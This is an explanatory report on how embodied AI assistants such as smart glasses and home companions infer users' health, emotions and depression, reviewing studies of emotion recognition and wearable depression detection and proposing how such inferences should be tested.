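# Sensitive inferences by embodied AI assistants and the limits of consent

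## What a sensitive inference is and how an assistant comes to draw one

A sensitive inference is a conclusion about a person's health, emotions, sexuality, beliefs or similar traits that the person did not disclose. People draw such conclusions about one another all the time, from a tired voice or a declined glass of wine. Software has also drawn them for years, mostly from what people typed, bought or clicked. Embodied assistants are AI assistants in physical devices that sense their surroundings, such as smart glasses, pendants, robots or home speakers with cameras. They add a new source of evidence, much of it from passive sensing, in which sensors collect data as a person goes about their life, without the person entering anything.

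"Embodied AI assistant" is a wider term here than "embodied AI" as roboticists use it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, concentrates on machines that perceive, reason and then act physically on the world. The wider term also covers smart glasses, which do not move anything, because inference depends much more on sensors and memory than on motors.

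### Devices on sale, and one still to come

According to Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026), Meta's Ray-Bans made smart glasses mainstream, while other makers are trying pins, pendants and voice recorders that clip magnetically to a phone. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses came out in September 2023 with a 12-megapixel camera and five microphones. The Meta Ray-Ban Display followed two years later with six microphones and a small screen for one eye. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both among twelve representative products, all with microphones and at least eleven with a camera. An "always on" device may keep only some of its parts running. In Xiaomi's glasses, a low-power chip constantly monitors for wake words and movement, while the main processor sleeps until it is needed. The heavy reasoning usually runs in the cloud.

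OpenAI wants to enter this market, but most of what the public knows about its plans is hearsay. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources, who described a portable, screenless speaker with a camera and other sensors. It would learn about its owner from their emails and grow more proactive over time. The plan in July 2026 was to unveil it that year and release it in 2027. Heise's *OpenAI's AI gadget will arrive in 2027* reports that an OpenAI executive had already told a court that no customer would receive a device before the end of February 2027. Apple has since sued over trade secrets and asked for an injunction, which could delay the launch, and OpenAI has countersued. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* reports that OpenAI was still preparing to enter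 the hardware market in late November.

According to heise, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the designer Jony Ive said in November 2025 that they wanted a device "that knows everything you've ever thought, read, and said." Nobody tells a device everything they have thought, so it could know all of that only by inferring the rest.

### From signal to action

Suppose a company sells a home companion with a camera, a microphone and a paired wristband, and wants it to detect when its user is becoming depressed. Five steps lead from the sensors to a consequence in the user's life.

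An assistant's microphone picks up sound, its camera picks up light, and a sensor on the user's wrist measures movement and pulse. Software turns these signals into features, which are compact quantities or descriptions such as words per minute, hours of sleep, or curtains still closed at noon. A model combines the features into a conclusion, for example that the user has probably been depressed for two weeks. The assistant stores this conclusion in its memory and later acts on it, for example by suggesting a walk, messaging a relative, softening its tone or no longer mentioning work.

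*From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) formalizes this loop for smart glasses as (y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B), in slightly simplified notation. The system F takes recent observations o, its current state s and the user's intent q, within a budget B of battery, heat and network. It returns feedback y, a new state s′ and, optionally, an action α. The state includes personal memory and is both an input and an output, so a conclusion drawn in March can affect a reply in June. The survey therefore treats a false memory as worse than a wrong answer. A user who gets a wrong answer can retry the question, but a false memory can keep affecting the wearer and other people long after it was formed.

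*Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on household agents, gives the standard example of a sensitive inference. An agent notices a specialized diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and infers that the user has diabetes. In their view, the core violation is that the agent creates and keeps this new fact, more than that it sees the three items. The agent can then act on the fact unasked or pass it to someone else.

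The example is a little too neat. An insulin pen by itself strongly suggests diabetes, and it may belong to the user's husband, in which case the assistant is right about the condition but wrong about who has it. It is also doubtful that the conclusion alone does any harm. A dinner guest who opens the fridge for milk will draw it too, and few people would call that a violation. The position paper's theory helps distinguish the assistant from the guest. It builds on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, in which a flow of information is proper or improper according to the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. A guest perhaps says nothing and forgets, but an assistant may keep the conclusion indefinitely, in a form that other software can search, under the control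 of a company whose staff the user has never met. The case for treating the inference itself as the harm is therefore strongest where the assistant stores it.

Assistants differ in what they store. *PREP* (2026), a memory system for first-person video, keeps only text and discards each clip after processing it. Its developers count this as a protection because a person can read, correct or remove a line of text, which they can't do with raw video or with embeddings (the lists of numbers in which models encode meaning). Text is easier to correct, but it also makes conclusions easiest to read. An insurer would learn more from "User injects insulin before meals", which contains no face or voice, than from an hour of kitchen footage. Conclusions can also outlast the recordings they came from. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026), which deals with wearable microphones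 that record all day, suggests deleting raw data within 24 hours, but a conclusion the assistant drew on the first day remains unless a separate rule covers it.

An assistant's actions can also let other people draw sensitive inferences about its user. If an assistant books a table and asks for the carbohydrate count of every dish, the restaurant can work out a diagnosis that the assistant never disclosed. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for such leaks in assistants that have memories of their users. A second model, playing the adversary, sees only one outgoing message, without the memories or the task, and makes up to three guesses at a private trait of the person behind it. It is instructed to avoid guesses that merely restate a request, such as needing transport or a particular meal, and to distinguish the writer from relatives.

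### Given, observed and inferred data

Personal data can be given, observed or inferred. Given data come from the person, as when the user tells the companion that a doctor has prescribed an antidepressant. Observed data come from a sensor, as when the wristband logs that its wearer lay still from two until six. Inferred data, such as "probably depressed", come from reasoning or prediction.

The line between observed and inferred data is less sharp than the labels suggest. A wristband that reports "four hours of sleep" measures movement and pulse and estimates sleep from them. The distinction is still useful because people remember roughly what they told a device and can imagine what a camera records, but they cannot list everything that could be inferred from that information. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, retells an experiment in which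 OpenAI's GPT-4 read a single Reddit post complaining about a nasty intersection and the wait for a "hook turn." The model inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers know that maneuver. Because the inference relied on what the model had learned from other people's text, guarding their own data more closely would have protected the writer only partly.

Whether the law treats an inferred diagnosis like one the user typed in is a separate matter, and the answer differs between jurisdictions.

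### Detectors and incidental inference

The companion's maker could build a detector to infer that a user is "probably depressed". A built-in detector is a component with set inputs and a named output, such as a "stress score" from 0 to 100. Because the maker chose to build it, they can test it against self-report (what people say they feel or have), describe it in a privacy notice and give the user a switch to turn it off.

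A general model can draw a sensitive inference without a dedicated detector. For example, a user asks the companion to plan the week's dinners and opens the fridge. The model receives an image showing an insulin pen next to the butter and returns a menu low in sugar. Nobody wrote a function to detect diabetes, and no database field is named for it, so the menu may be the only trace of the inference.

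Incidental inference of this kind is harder to govern than a detector. The maker cannot list the conclusions in advance, because they depend on what happens to be in the room. Ogbogu likewise notes that older systems had particular inputs and foreseeable uses, whereas even the developers of a general language model may not know what it will infer. The maker can therefore disclose such inferences only in vague terms. There is also no component to switch off. An instruction never to mention health changes what the assistant says, but the pen may still influence the menu.

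The maker of an assistant can test how well its model infers each trait on a list of sensitive traits, which is close to the audit that Ogbogu wants the law to require. Such an audit measures what the model can infer, but it does not show whether the model drew a given inference in a particular home.

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose going further and penalizing the agent for the inference itself. The agent receives a reward for the task and a privacy penalty that depends on the situation, the action and a term I, a probability distribution over the user's sensitive traits that the agent computes before it acts. A user-specific weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. They report no experiment, and the proposal assumes that I is directly available. A detector produces I as its output, but with a general model somebody would first have to extract it.

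Proactive features make the problem larger because the model takes in more. *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants on AI glasses, gives the example of a wearer who leaves a tap running while cooking. To catch this, the glasses have to observe continuously in the background and work out what the wearer is trying to do, without any instruction. That continuous observation also captures things unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a medicine cabinet.

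Engineers have long trained specialized models to detect sensitive traits in a voice. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tests whether general audio models, which learn from huge collections of recordings but aren't trained for this task, can also detect them from the voice alone.

### What models infer from images and video

*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to wearable assistants. It examines what first-person video reveals about the person wearing the camera, whose face is almost never in the picture, whereas most work on camera privacy concerns the people in front of the lens. The study used 5,625 clips of more than 800 people in 131 settings from one public dataset, and 4,000 clips of daily life at home, filmed by 112 people, from another.

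The researchers set seven tasks. Three were classification tasks, in which the attacker had to pick the wearer's gender (from two options), race (three) and age group (three). The other four were matching tasks, such as finding more footage of the same wearer or the place where the wearer had recorded a clip. Classification was scored by the share of correct answers, and matching by the hit rate, the share of queries for which a correct clip appeared among the top k results. The attackers ranged from someone with an off-the-shelf model and no training data to someone with a pool of third-person footage, such as security camera video, in which the wearer might also appear.

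In the off-the-shelf attack, models with no special training recovered traits such as identity, scene, gender and race with 70 to 80 percent accuracy. The look and posture of hands hint at gender, race and age, while backgrounds and objects hint at place and activity. Adding third-person footage of the same person markedly raised the success rate for demographic traits.

Random guessing would get gender right half the time and race a third of the time if the groups were of equal size, so 75 percent accuracy is further above chance for race than for gender. Many wearers had not reported their own demographics, and the team paid crowd workers to label everyone from the third-person videos. The percentages therefore measure agreement with strangers' impressions. The study is good evidence that a camera pointing away from its wearer still reveals personal information about them. None of its seven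 tasks concerns health or mood, so it doesn't show whether the companion could recognize depression.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared how well models and human volunteers could infer twelve personal traits, including health, from synthetic social media posts that combined text and images. The volunteers could view the posts as often as they liked and use search engines and even language models, but they averaged only 36.28 percent. Every model scored higher and took far less time. Images did not always help, since they can add little or even cause confusion on topics that people tend to spell out in words. Because the posts were synthetic, they may contain clearer clues than real people's posts do.

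For a device that stays in a home for years, inferences from many images combined are probably a larger worry than inferences from a single image. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites studies in which pooling signals from several images gave a much more detailed profile than single images did, and a companion device has months of images to combine.

Plain accuracy is a poor yardstick for a health inference in any case. A companion that never flagged anyone would be right about every user who is not depressed, which is most users, and would be useless. Medical testing uses better measures:

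- Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged.
- Predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and it depends on how common the condition is.

### What the companion's user stands to gain and lose

The companion could help its user a lot. Depression can develop before a person notices it, and a device that detected the change in sleep and speech might prompt them to see a doctor weeks earlier. It could also alert somebody if the situation became dangerous. The user would not have to fill in a mood questionnaire every evening, which is part of the reason makers like passive sensing.

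The first harm is exposure, since a partner could read the assistant's memory or a thief could steal it. Li and colleagues expect commercial pressure on users to share first-person video, such as offers of free storage in return for the right to mine it, and they name insurers collecting health information as likely takers. An employer might also want the information. The company that provides the assistant could manipulate the user itself, because knowing when the user is low tells it when they are easiest to sell to.

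An assistant's inference can also be wrong. A false alarm can lead to an awkward call to a relative, or to a note in the assistant's memory that affects every later conversation. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what AI models infer from their social media videos. Their fears included identification, misuse, surveillance and harm from wrong conclusions. One participant had seen a model get an occupation wrong, and another was shaken because a model correctly named the street from a photo of a pigeon. The group was small, and eleven of them were students. They were also discussing videos they had chosen to post, whereas a home companion records people who have not chosen to share anything in particular that day.

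The maker's decisions have a natural order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. The maker first has to find out whether the companion can tell a depressed user from a tired or quiet one, because a contract or consent form can't make up for a conclusion that is mostly wrong. If the inference is accurate enough to be useful, the maker needs to know how the law classifies it in Europe, the United States and China, and whether any rule forbids, licenses or requires it regardless of the user's consent. Only then is it worth asking the user. The user's consent doesn't cover a partner or visiting friend, so the maker has to consider their position separately. Finally, the maker has to build limits into the device for whatever it is still allowed to do, and test that they hold.

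## Testing whether the assistant can read emotions

A companion that watches for depression would draw on smaller conclusions, such as that its user sounded flat this morning or seemed tense at dinner. It would reach them through emotion recognition, in which software assigns an emotional state to a person based on their face, voice, body or physiological signals. Developers usually report the software's accuracy as a single percentage, which means little unless they also say what they compared its answers with.

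### What counts as a correct answer

Suppose the user says she is fine and the companion labels her "sad". Researchers could check the label by asking her how she feels, or by having onlookers watch a recording of her and vote on how she seems. If she were an actor, they could compare the label with the emotion the director had asked for.

Most datasets rely on acted performances or on labels chosen by a vote among observers, because these are easier to collect than self-reports. Actors recorded the clips in CREMA-D and RAVDESS, two standard collections of emotional speech. *MELT* (2025) mentions that another standard test, MELD, consists of scenes from the sitcom "Friends". Self-reports are much rarer and have their own faults, since people misremember, hide distress or lack a word for their state. But the companion's maker wants to know how the user feels, and neither a script nor a panel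 of strangers can establish that.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how well a score on onlookers' labels carries over to self-report. They used two scales in place of named emotions. Valence runs from negative to positive, and activation (also called arousal) runs from calm to excited. Their measure of agreement was the concordance correlation coefficient:

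CCC = 2·s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are two sets of ratings, s_xy is their covariance, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. A CCC of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Unlike ordinary correlation, CCC is lower if one set of ratings is consistently higher than the other, even when the two rise and fall together.

The team trained speech and text models on podcast clips that onlookers had rated, then tested them on MuSE, a set of 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state right afterwards. The speech model's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for activation was .48 against onlookers' ratings of MuSE but .03 against the speakers' own. The text models did better on valence, but their CCC also fell, from just over .6 against onlookers' ratings to about .3 against the speakers' own.

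Better models alone would not fix this, because the onlookers did no better. In MuSE, agreement between their ratings and the speakers' own was −.04 for activation and .30 for valence, so a model that copied onlookers perfectly would copy their mistakes. Agreement was much higher in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, at .56 for activation and .78 for valence. But the IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings, which made them partly onlookers too. A maker that let its test users review the footage before answering would probably get an inflated score.

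Agreement also depends on what people talk about. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score how much each recording's content mattered to the speaker, from 1 to 5. On MuSE, the same model's estimates of valence reached a CCC of .8 at level 5 and were close to zero at levels 1 and 2. This suggests that a companion may read a user's emotions much better when she talks about her divorce than when she orders groceries. The researchers checked only a tenth of the 1-to-5 scores by hand, so independent raters still need to confirm the result.

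### The dispute over faces

Emotion recognition from faces grew out of basic-emotion theory, which is most closely associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman. The theory holds that people everywhere share a few distinct emotions, each with its own facial expression. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lists Ekman's six as surprise, happiness, anger, fear, disgust and sadness. Rival theories place emotions in a continuous space, usually of valence and arousal. Ekman's theory suited engineers because it gave them a short list of labels and a visible sign for each. Most face datasets still use his six plus "neutral", and some add "contempt".

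*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the link is too weak to infer an emotion from a face. People express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and similar facial movements accompany different emotions. By Barrett's estimate, people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they concentrate, so an assistant that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it and could mistake concentration for anger.

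In the same issue of the journal, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner took a different view in *Mapping the Passions*. They argued that research had concentrated on too few emotions and too narrow a set of signals, and that the face, voice and body together convey many more states, often blended. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues at Google used a neural network to find 16 kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries. They reported that these expressions occurred in similar contexts around the world, with about 70 percent of the pattern preserved across 12 regions.

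The video study is good evidence that facial expressions are not arbitrary. However, it linked expressions to contexts, such as a wedding or a fireworks display, and the researchers did not ask the people in the videos what they felt. Both sides could be right, because faces can carry information on average over millions of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at a given moment, which is what the companion has to infer.

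### A robot, twenty people and forty conversations

A user study from May 2026 comes close to the companion's situation. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people talk to a humanoid robot that led the conversation. The 13 women and seven men were aged 22 to 90, with a mean of 55. Each had two unscripted conversations of about five minutes in a laboratory.

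A generative model played a friend, a psychologist or an expert and tried to evoke an assigned emotion without naming it. The assigned emotions ranged from surprise to disgust in the first round, and the emotion was always happiness in the second. After each conversation, participants marked their feelings on a grid of valence and arousal and chose a label. The researchers compared these self-reports with the output of a neural network that classified faces and a module that used GPT-4 to analyze what the participant had said.

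The facial module matched self-reports in 5 of 21 conversations (23.8 percent), against 16.7 percent expected from random guessing among its six emotions. This figure excludes the other 19 of the 40 conversations, after which participants reported "calmness", "attention" or "neutral", which the module could not return. Random guessing would get at least five right about a quarter of the time, so the study doesn't establish that the module was better than chance. A program that always answered "happiness" would have been right 14 times.

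Most of the module's errors were unflattering to the participants. It classified 25 of the 40 conversations as disgust or anger. Participants reported attention after eight conversations, and the module classified five of those as disgust. The researchers attribute this to a "poker face", the serious look with a furrowed brow that people adopt when concentrating on talking to a machine. A companion with this fault might classify its user as hostile whenever she was listening.

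The language module was right in 18 of 40 conversations (45 percent), and it had more emotions to choose from. Always answering "happiness" would have been right in 35 percent. The module recognized happiness in 12 of 14 cases, but attention in only one of eight and calmness in two of nine. It also tended to mistake the emotion in a story for the speaker's current mood, so it could label a participant who cheerfully recalled an old fright as afraid. GPT-4 had also led the conversations, and if it analyzed each one in the same session, it had already been told which emotion to evoke.

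The sample was small, and Dragut and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory may have made people stiffer than they would be at home. They tested one specialized face network, so a newer model might do better with the same faces. Each five-minute period also has only one label, even though people's feelings change during it.

Participants nevertheless gave the robot good marks for understanding their emotions, 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second. The maker therefore can't treat users' satisfaction as evidence that the companion's emotion recognition works.

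### Higher scores on labeled faces, voices and video

Models do much better on benchmarks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 20 general models on 11,072 labeled faces from four datasets, giving them a fixed list of emotions to choose from. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 61.55 percent, where guessing would yield between 12.5 and 14.3 percent. It recognized 82 percent of the happy faces, 60 percent of the sad ones, 49 percent of the angry ones and 42 percent of the disgusted ones, but only 9 percent of those showing contempt. Accuracy also varied by dataset, with the best model reaching almost 79 percent on RAF-DB and none exceeding 51 percent on AffectNet.

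OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 23 percent, largely because it tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. The benchmark had no option to decline, and answering "neutral" still makes a claim about the person.

In November 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues published *UEmo-D1*, which reports results for newer general models and for their own small specialized model, UEmo-D1, trained on nearly a million examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a selection of their tests. The version of GPT-5.6 Luna they tested did not accept audio-only input.

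| Test material | Chance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | UEmo-D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face images (FERPlus) | 12.5 | 67.6 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| Face images (CAER-S) | 14.3 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 51.6 |
| Faces in video (DFEW) | 14.3 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 69.8 |
| Acted voices (CREMA-D) | 16.7 | 68.2 | – | 67.8 |
| Acted speech (RAVDESS) | 12.5 | 39.2 | – | 79.2 |
| Acted conversations, audio only (IEMOCAP) | 25.0 | 72.5 | – | 73.6 |
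| Sitcom scenes with sound (MELD) | 14.3 | 50.6 | 35.4 | 68.8 |

The newer general models have improved unevenly. On FERPlus, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about twice as high as GPT-5 had in the 2025 benchmark, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two benchmarks used different samples, so small differences in scores mean little. Wu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

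These scores are higher than the robot's partly because the labels record what actors performed or onlookers saw. Familiarity with the datasets also helps. When Wu and colleagues left the face datasets out of UEmo-D1's training, its accuracy on faces dropped from 66.8 to 30.2 percent, well below that of the general models. Much of the specialized model's advantage therefore comes from learning how these collections look and how people labeled them, and none of them includes the user's own kitchen.

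Some tests are also easier than their names suggest. UEmo-D1 averages 77.6 percent across ten tests on video conversations, but six of them consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clip shows fear. General models score above 80 percent on the fear test, probably because few clips show fear and "no" is usually right. UEmo-D1 gets 66.2 percent right when face and voice convey the same emotion, but 47.6 percent when they conflict, as with a poker face and a warm voice.

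Language models have had trouble inferring emotions from words alone. Shu and colleagues collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings. They then hid the emotion words and asked 14 models to fill them in. The models rarely found the exact word, though some got the broad emotion right. All 14 date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites other studies in which language models handled simple positive and negative sentiment well but had trouble with complex feelings and leaned toward negative ones.

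### Wristbands against people's own reports

Hiding an emotion from the face doesn't change a person's pulse, so the maker may hope that the wristband will do better than the camera. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* explains how one common band, the Garmin Vivosmart 4, calculates its stress score. An optical sensor records the heartbeat. Every three minutes, an algorithm uses heart rate variability, the small changes in the time between beats, to produce a score from 0 to 100. It gives no score during exercise, but posture and time of day may still affect the result. The score estimates how aroused the body is, which can be pleasant or unpleasant.

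*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared readings from a Garmin band with wearers' own reports. Ecological momentary assessment means asking people how they feel several times a day as they go about their lives. Nearly 800 students wore the band for three months and answered questions four times a day (Athletech News, *Smartwatch stress scores rarely match reality researchers say*). The bands tracked how well students had slept, but their readings correlated only weakly with reported fatigue and stress (University of Marburg, *New publication about EMA*). One of the researchers told Leiden University (2025) that the stress data were "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress."

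Laboratory studies of wearables often use data from very few people. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students and found that half used the same dataset of 15 people, 12 men and three women. The participants were stressed by laboratory tasks. This kind of stress is easier to label than stress from work, but may not resemble it.

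### Differences between groups

An emotion-reading system can be accurate on average and still fail for some people. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial face services on photos of 400 professional basketball players. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Rhue did not know what the players felt, but differences in feeling can't easily explain why players who smiled equally got different scores. Both services are now old, and Microsoft has since withdrawn emotion inference from its service. The results therefore don't show how current models would perform, but they are a reason to test them.

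Recent research often can't show whether a system reads emotions equally well across different groups of people. Sathyanarayana and colleagues found that 27.6 percent of the wearable studies did not report how many men and women took part. Wu and colleagues break their results down by dataset and task, but not by age, sex or ethnicity. Dragut and colleagues deliberately recruited people of a wide range of ages, but 20 people are too few to compare old and young. A companion for older people would need that comparison most, because age changes both faces and voices.

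### Whether knowing the person helps

The companion has an advantage over a benchmark model because it lives with the same user for months. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which outsiders were poor at working out writers' private states, while readers from the writer's own social group did better. *Emotion as a Distribution* (Lin, Yang and Chen, 2026) hints at a similar effect in machines. It reports that systems reach about 78 to 80 percent on IEMOCAP when a random split puts the test speakers in the training data too, and about 70 to 75 percent when all test speakers are new. Such a split inflates a benchmark score, but a companion that has learned its user's voice might legitimately improve in the same way. The two ranges come from different systems and measures, so the gap is only a rough guide.

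Researchers are trying personal calibration with wristbands. *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough* (2026) adjusts a stress classifier to each new person using readings taken when that person was not stressed. *AdaptStress* (2026) builds personalized predictions from 16 people who wore Garmin bands for 10 to 15 weeks. Samples this small can't show how much personal calibration would help the general public.

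Calibration also poses a problem for the companion's maker, because the user has to tell the software when she is calm before it can infer how she feels. If she is already depressed when she starts using the companion, it may treat that state as normal and fail to detect her depression.

### A test for the companion

The maker should lend the device to people whose recordings were not used to train it. If the device calibrates itself to each user, the test should include that step and score only the days that follow. Participants should use the device at home for several weeks, with the usual bad light, television noise and visitors.

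A phone should prompt participants a few times a day to report how they feel at that moment, before they see any footage or the companion's guess. The questions should cover pleasant and quiet states as well as distress. *Are you stressed or just excited?* is a good model. In that study, 95 Dutch students reported positive and negative emotions five times a day for 28 days while their Garmin bands recorded continuously.

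At a minimum, the assistant should beat random guessing. It should also beat a program that always gives the most common answer and one that always gives the user's usual mood. The last comparison matters because some people report more stress than others all year round, so an assistant could score well by learning which users are usually stressed, without detecting changes in anyone's mood.

The test needs enough reports to tell skill from luck. It takes about 230 independent reports to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 23.8 percent from 16.7 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Many reports from one person provide less evidence than the same number from different people. The maker should plan to collect enough reports within each group it wants to compare, such as age groups, men and women, people with different skin tones and accents, and people whose faces move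 less because of illness. It should also publish which mistakes the assistant makes for each group, since wrongly labeling someone angry could do more damage than wrongly labeling them calm.

The companion should be free to give no answer, with the maker reporting both how often it answers and how often those answers are right. This only works if its confidence means something. A common check is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

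ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. On faces, the gap was 3.9 percentage points for UEmo-D1 and between 22 and 30 for three general open models. These gaps compare the models' confidence with how often they matched the datasets' labels, so the maker would have to repeat the check with self-reports.

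When confidence is low, or the user's face and words don't match, the companion can ask. Dragut and colleagues recommend a direct question such as "How are you finding this conversation?" The user can then correct the companion or decline to answer.

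## Testing whether the assistant can detect illness, depression and pregnancy

Depression should be easier to detect than a passing mood because it lasts for weeks, so the companion can combine data from many nights of sleep and many days of movement. Researchers can also check its results against an established standard, such as a clinician's interview or the PHQ-9 questionnaire. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about the past two weeks and is scored from 0 to 27, with a score of 10 or higher usually counted as a positive screen.

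### Depression from a wristband

The results that look strongest come from a meta-analysis. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 studies published between 2019 and 2023, almost all of which used wrist-worn devices. Fourteen tested whether a model could tell depressed people from healthy ones. Pooled sensitivity was 89 percent (95 percent confidence interval 83 to 93) and pooled specificity was 93 percent (87 to 96).

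The studies' results differ much more than these intervals indicate. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was above 96 percent for both measures. Two teams even got very different results from the same public dataset, Depresjon. One team's neural network had a sensitivity of 65 percent and a specificity of 78 percent, while the other team reported up to 99 percent for both. The first team counted each of the 55 participants once, but the second cut the recordings into 3,574 samples. If samples from one person end up in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognizing that person's habits. Another explanation, offered by Liu and colleagues, is that the second team used only recordings made at night.

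According to the review, 11 of the 16 studies used the Depresjon dataset. At least nine used the same 55 people, 23 of them depressed, so the review's total of 1,189 patients counts those people at least nine times. Without the repeats, the detection figures come from at most about 400 different people. The review also pooled several studies more than once, with a different algorithm each time. Liu and colleagues rated the risk of bias in model evaluation as high for seven of the 16 studies and unclear for three more.

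Most of these studies compared patients with healthy volunteers, which is easier than the companion's task. In a real home, the companion would also encounter people who may sleep badly and move less because of flu, a newborn baby or a recent bereavement.

The maker wants to know when a user is *becoming* depressed, and only two of the studies tested anything close to that. Their models were meant to detect depressive episodes, mostly in people who already had a diagnosis. Pooled sensitivity was 86 percent, but specificity was only 65 percent, so the models wrongly flagged about a third of the cases without an episode.

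### Whether a model works on new people

A model trained on patients may not work for the general public. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* (Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues, 2026) combined data from two groups who had worn the same model of Garmin band. In the Netherlands, 187 students wore it for three months, and in Trier, Germany, 95 outpatients starting therapy wore it for two weeks. The researchers used only the students' first two weeks of data, to match the outpatients. On the PHQ-9, 82 of the outpatients and 47 of the students scored 10 or more.

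The researchers mixed the groups, trained a model on 70 percent of the people and tested it on the remaining 85 people. Its area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC) was 0.82. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The researchers then tried a rule that ignored the wristband and used only the study each person came from. It had an AUC of 0.78 and classified 68 of the 85 people correctly, one more than the wristband model. A model that used both the wristband data and the study classified 69 correctly and had an AUC of 0.85, so the wristband data helped, but not by much. The two groups differed in age, nationality and way of life, and a wristband can pick up some of those differences without detecting depression. When the researchers adjusted for age,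 the wristband model's AUC fell to 0.71.

The study could not show whether a model trained on the students would work on the outpatients, or the reverse, because too few of the outpatients were free of depression. The results table also appears to swap the wristband model's sensitivity and specificity. It lists them as 83 percent and 73 percent, but by the paper's counts, the model identified 27 of 37 depressed people (73 percent sensitivity) and correctly classified 40 of the other 48 as not depressed (83 percent specificity).

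External validation means testing a model on people from a different place or study than those who supplied its training data. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, writes that only 2 percent of passive-sensing studies include it. That figure comes from *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning With Wearables* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 42 studies of clinically diagnosed disorders and found external validation in one. The models in the other 41 might work well elsewhere, but nobody had shown that they did. The median study had about 60 participants, and 19 of the 42 collected data for a week or less, which is shorter than the two weeks the PHQ-9 asks about.

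Longer studies are rare. Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, looked for studies up to 2022 that followed people with a diagnosis for at least 12 weeks. They found nine, and only one could distinguish worsening, relapse and recovery. Four reported accuracies of 81 to 91 percent in predicting depression, and models fitted to the individual did better.

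The study closest to the companion's situation is a small pilot. In *Detection of Depressive Symptoms in College Students Using Multimodal Passive Sensing Data*, Borelli, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 28 students a ring and a smartwatch and recorded how they used their phones. Over three months, the students completed 355 usable questionnaires, a weekly version of the PHQ-9 depression scale. Poor sleep and missed calls or messages were the most useful signs. Agreement between the model and the questionnaires, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the team had excluded students who met the criteria for depression at the start, and it counted any score above 4 as positive. The model therefore detected mild symptoms, which many people have at some point without being ill.

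### Pregnancy and sleep in Apple's data

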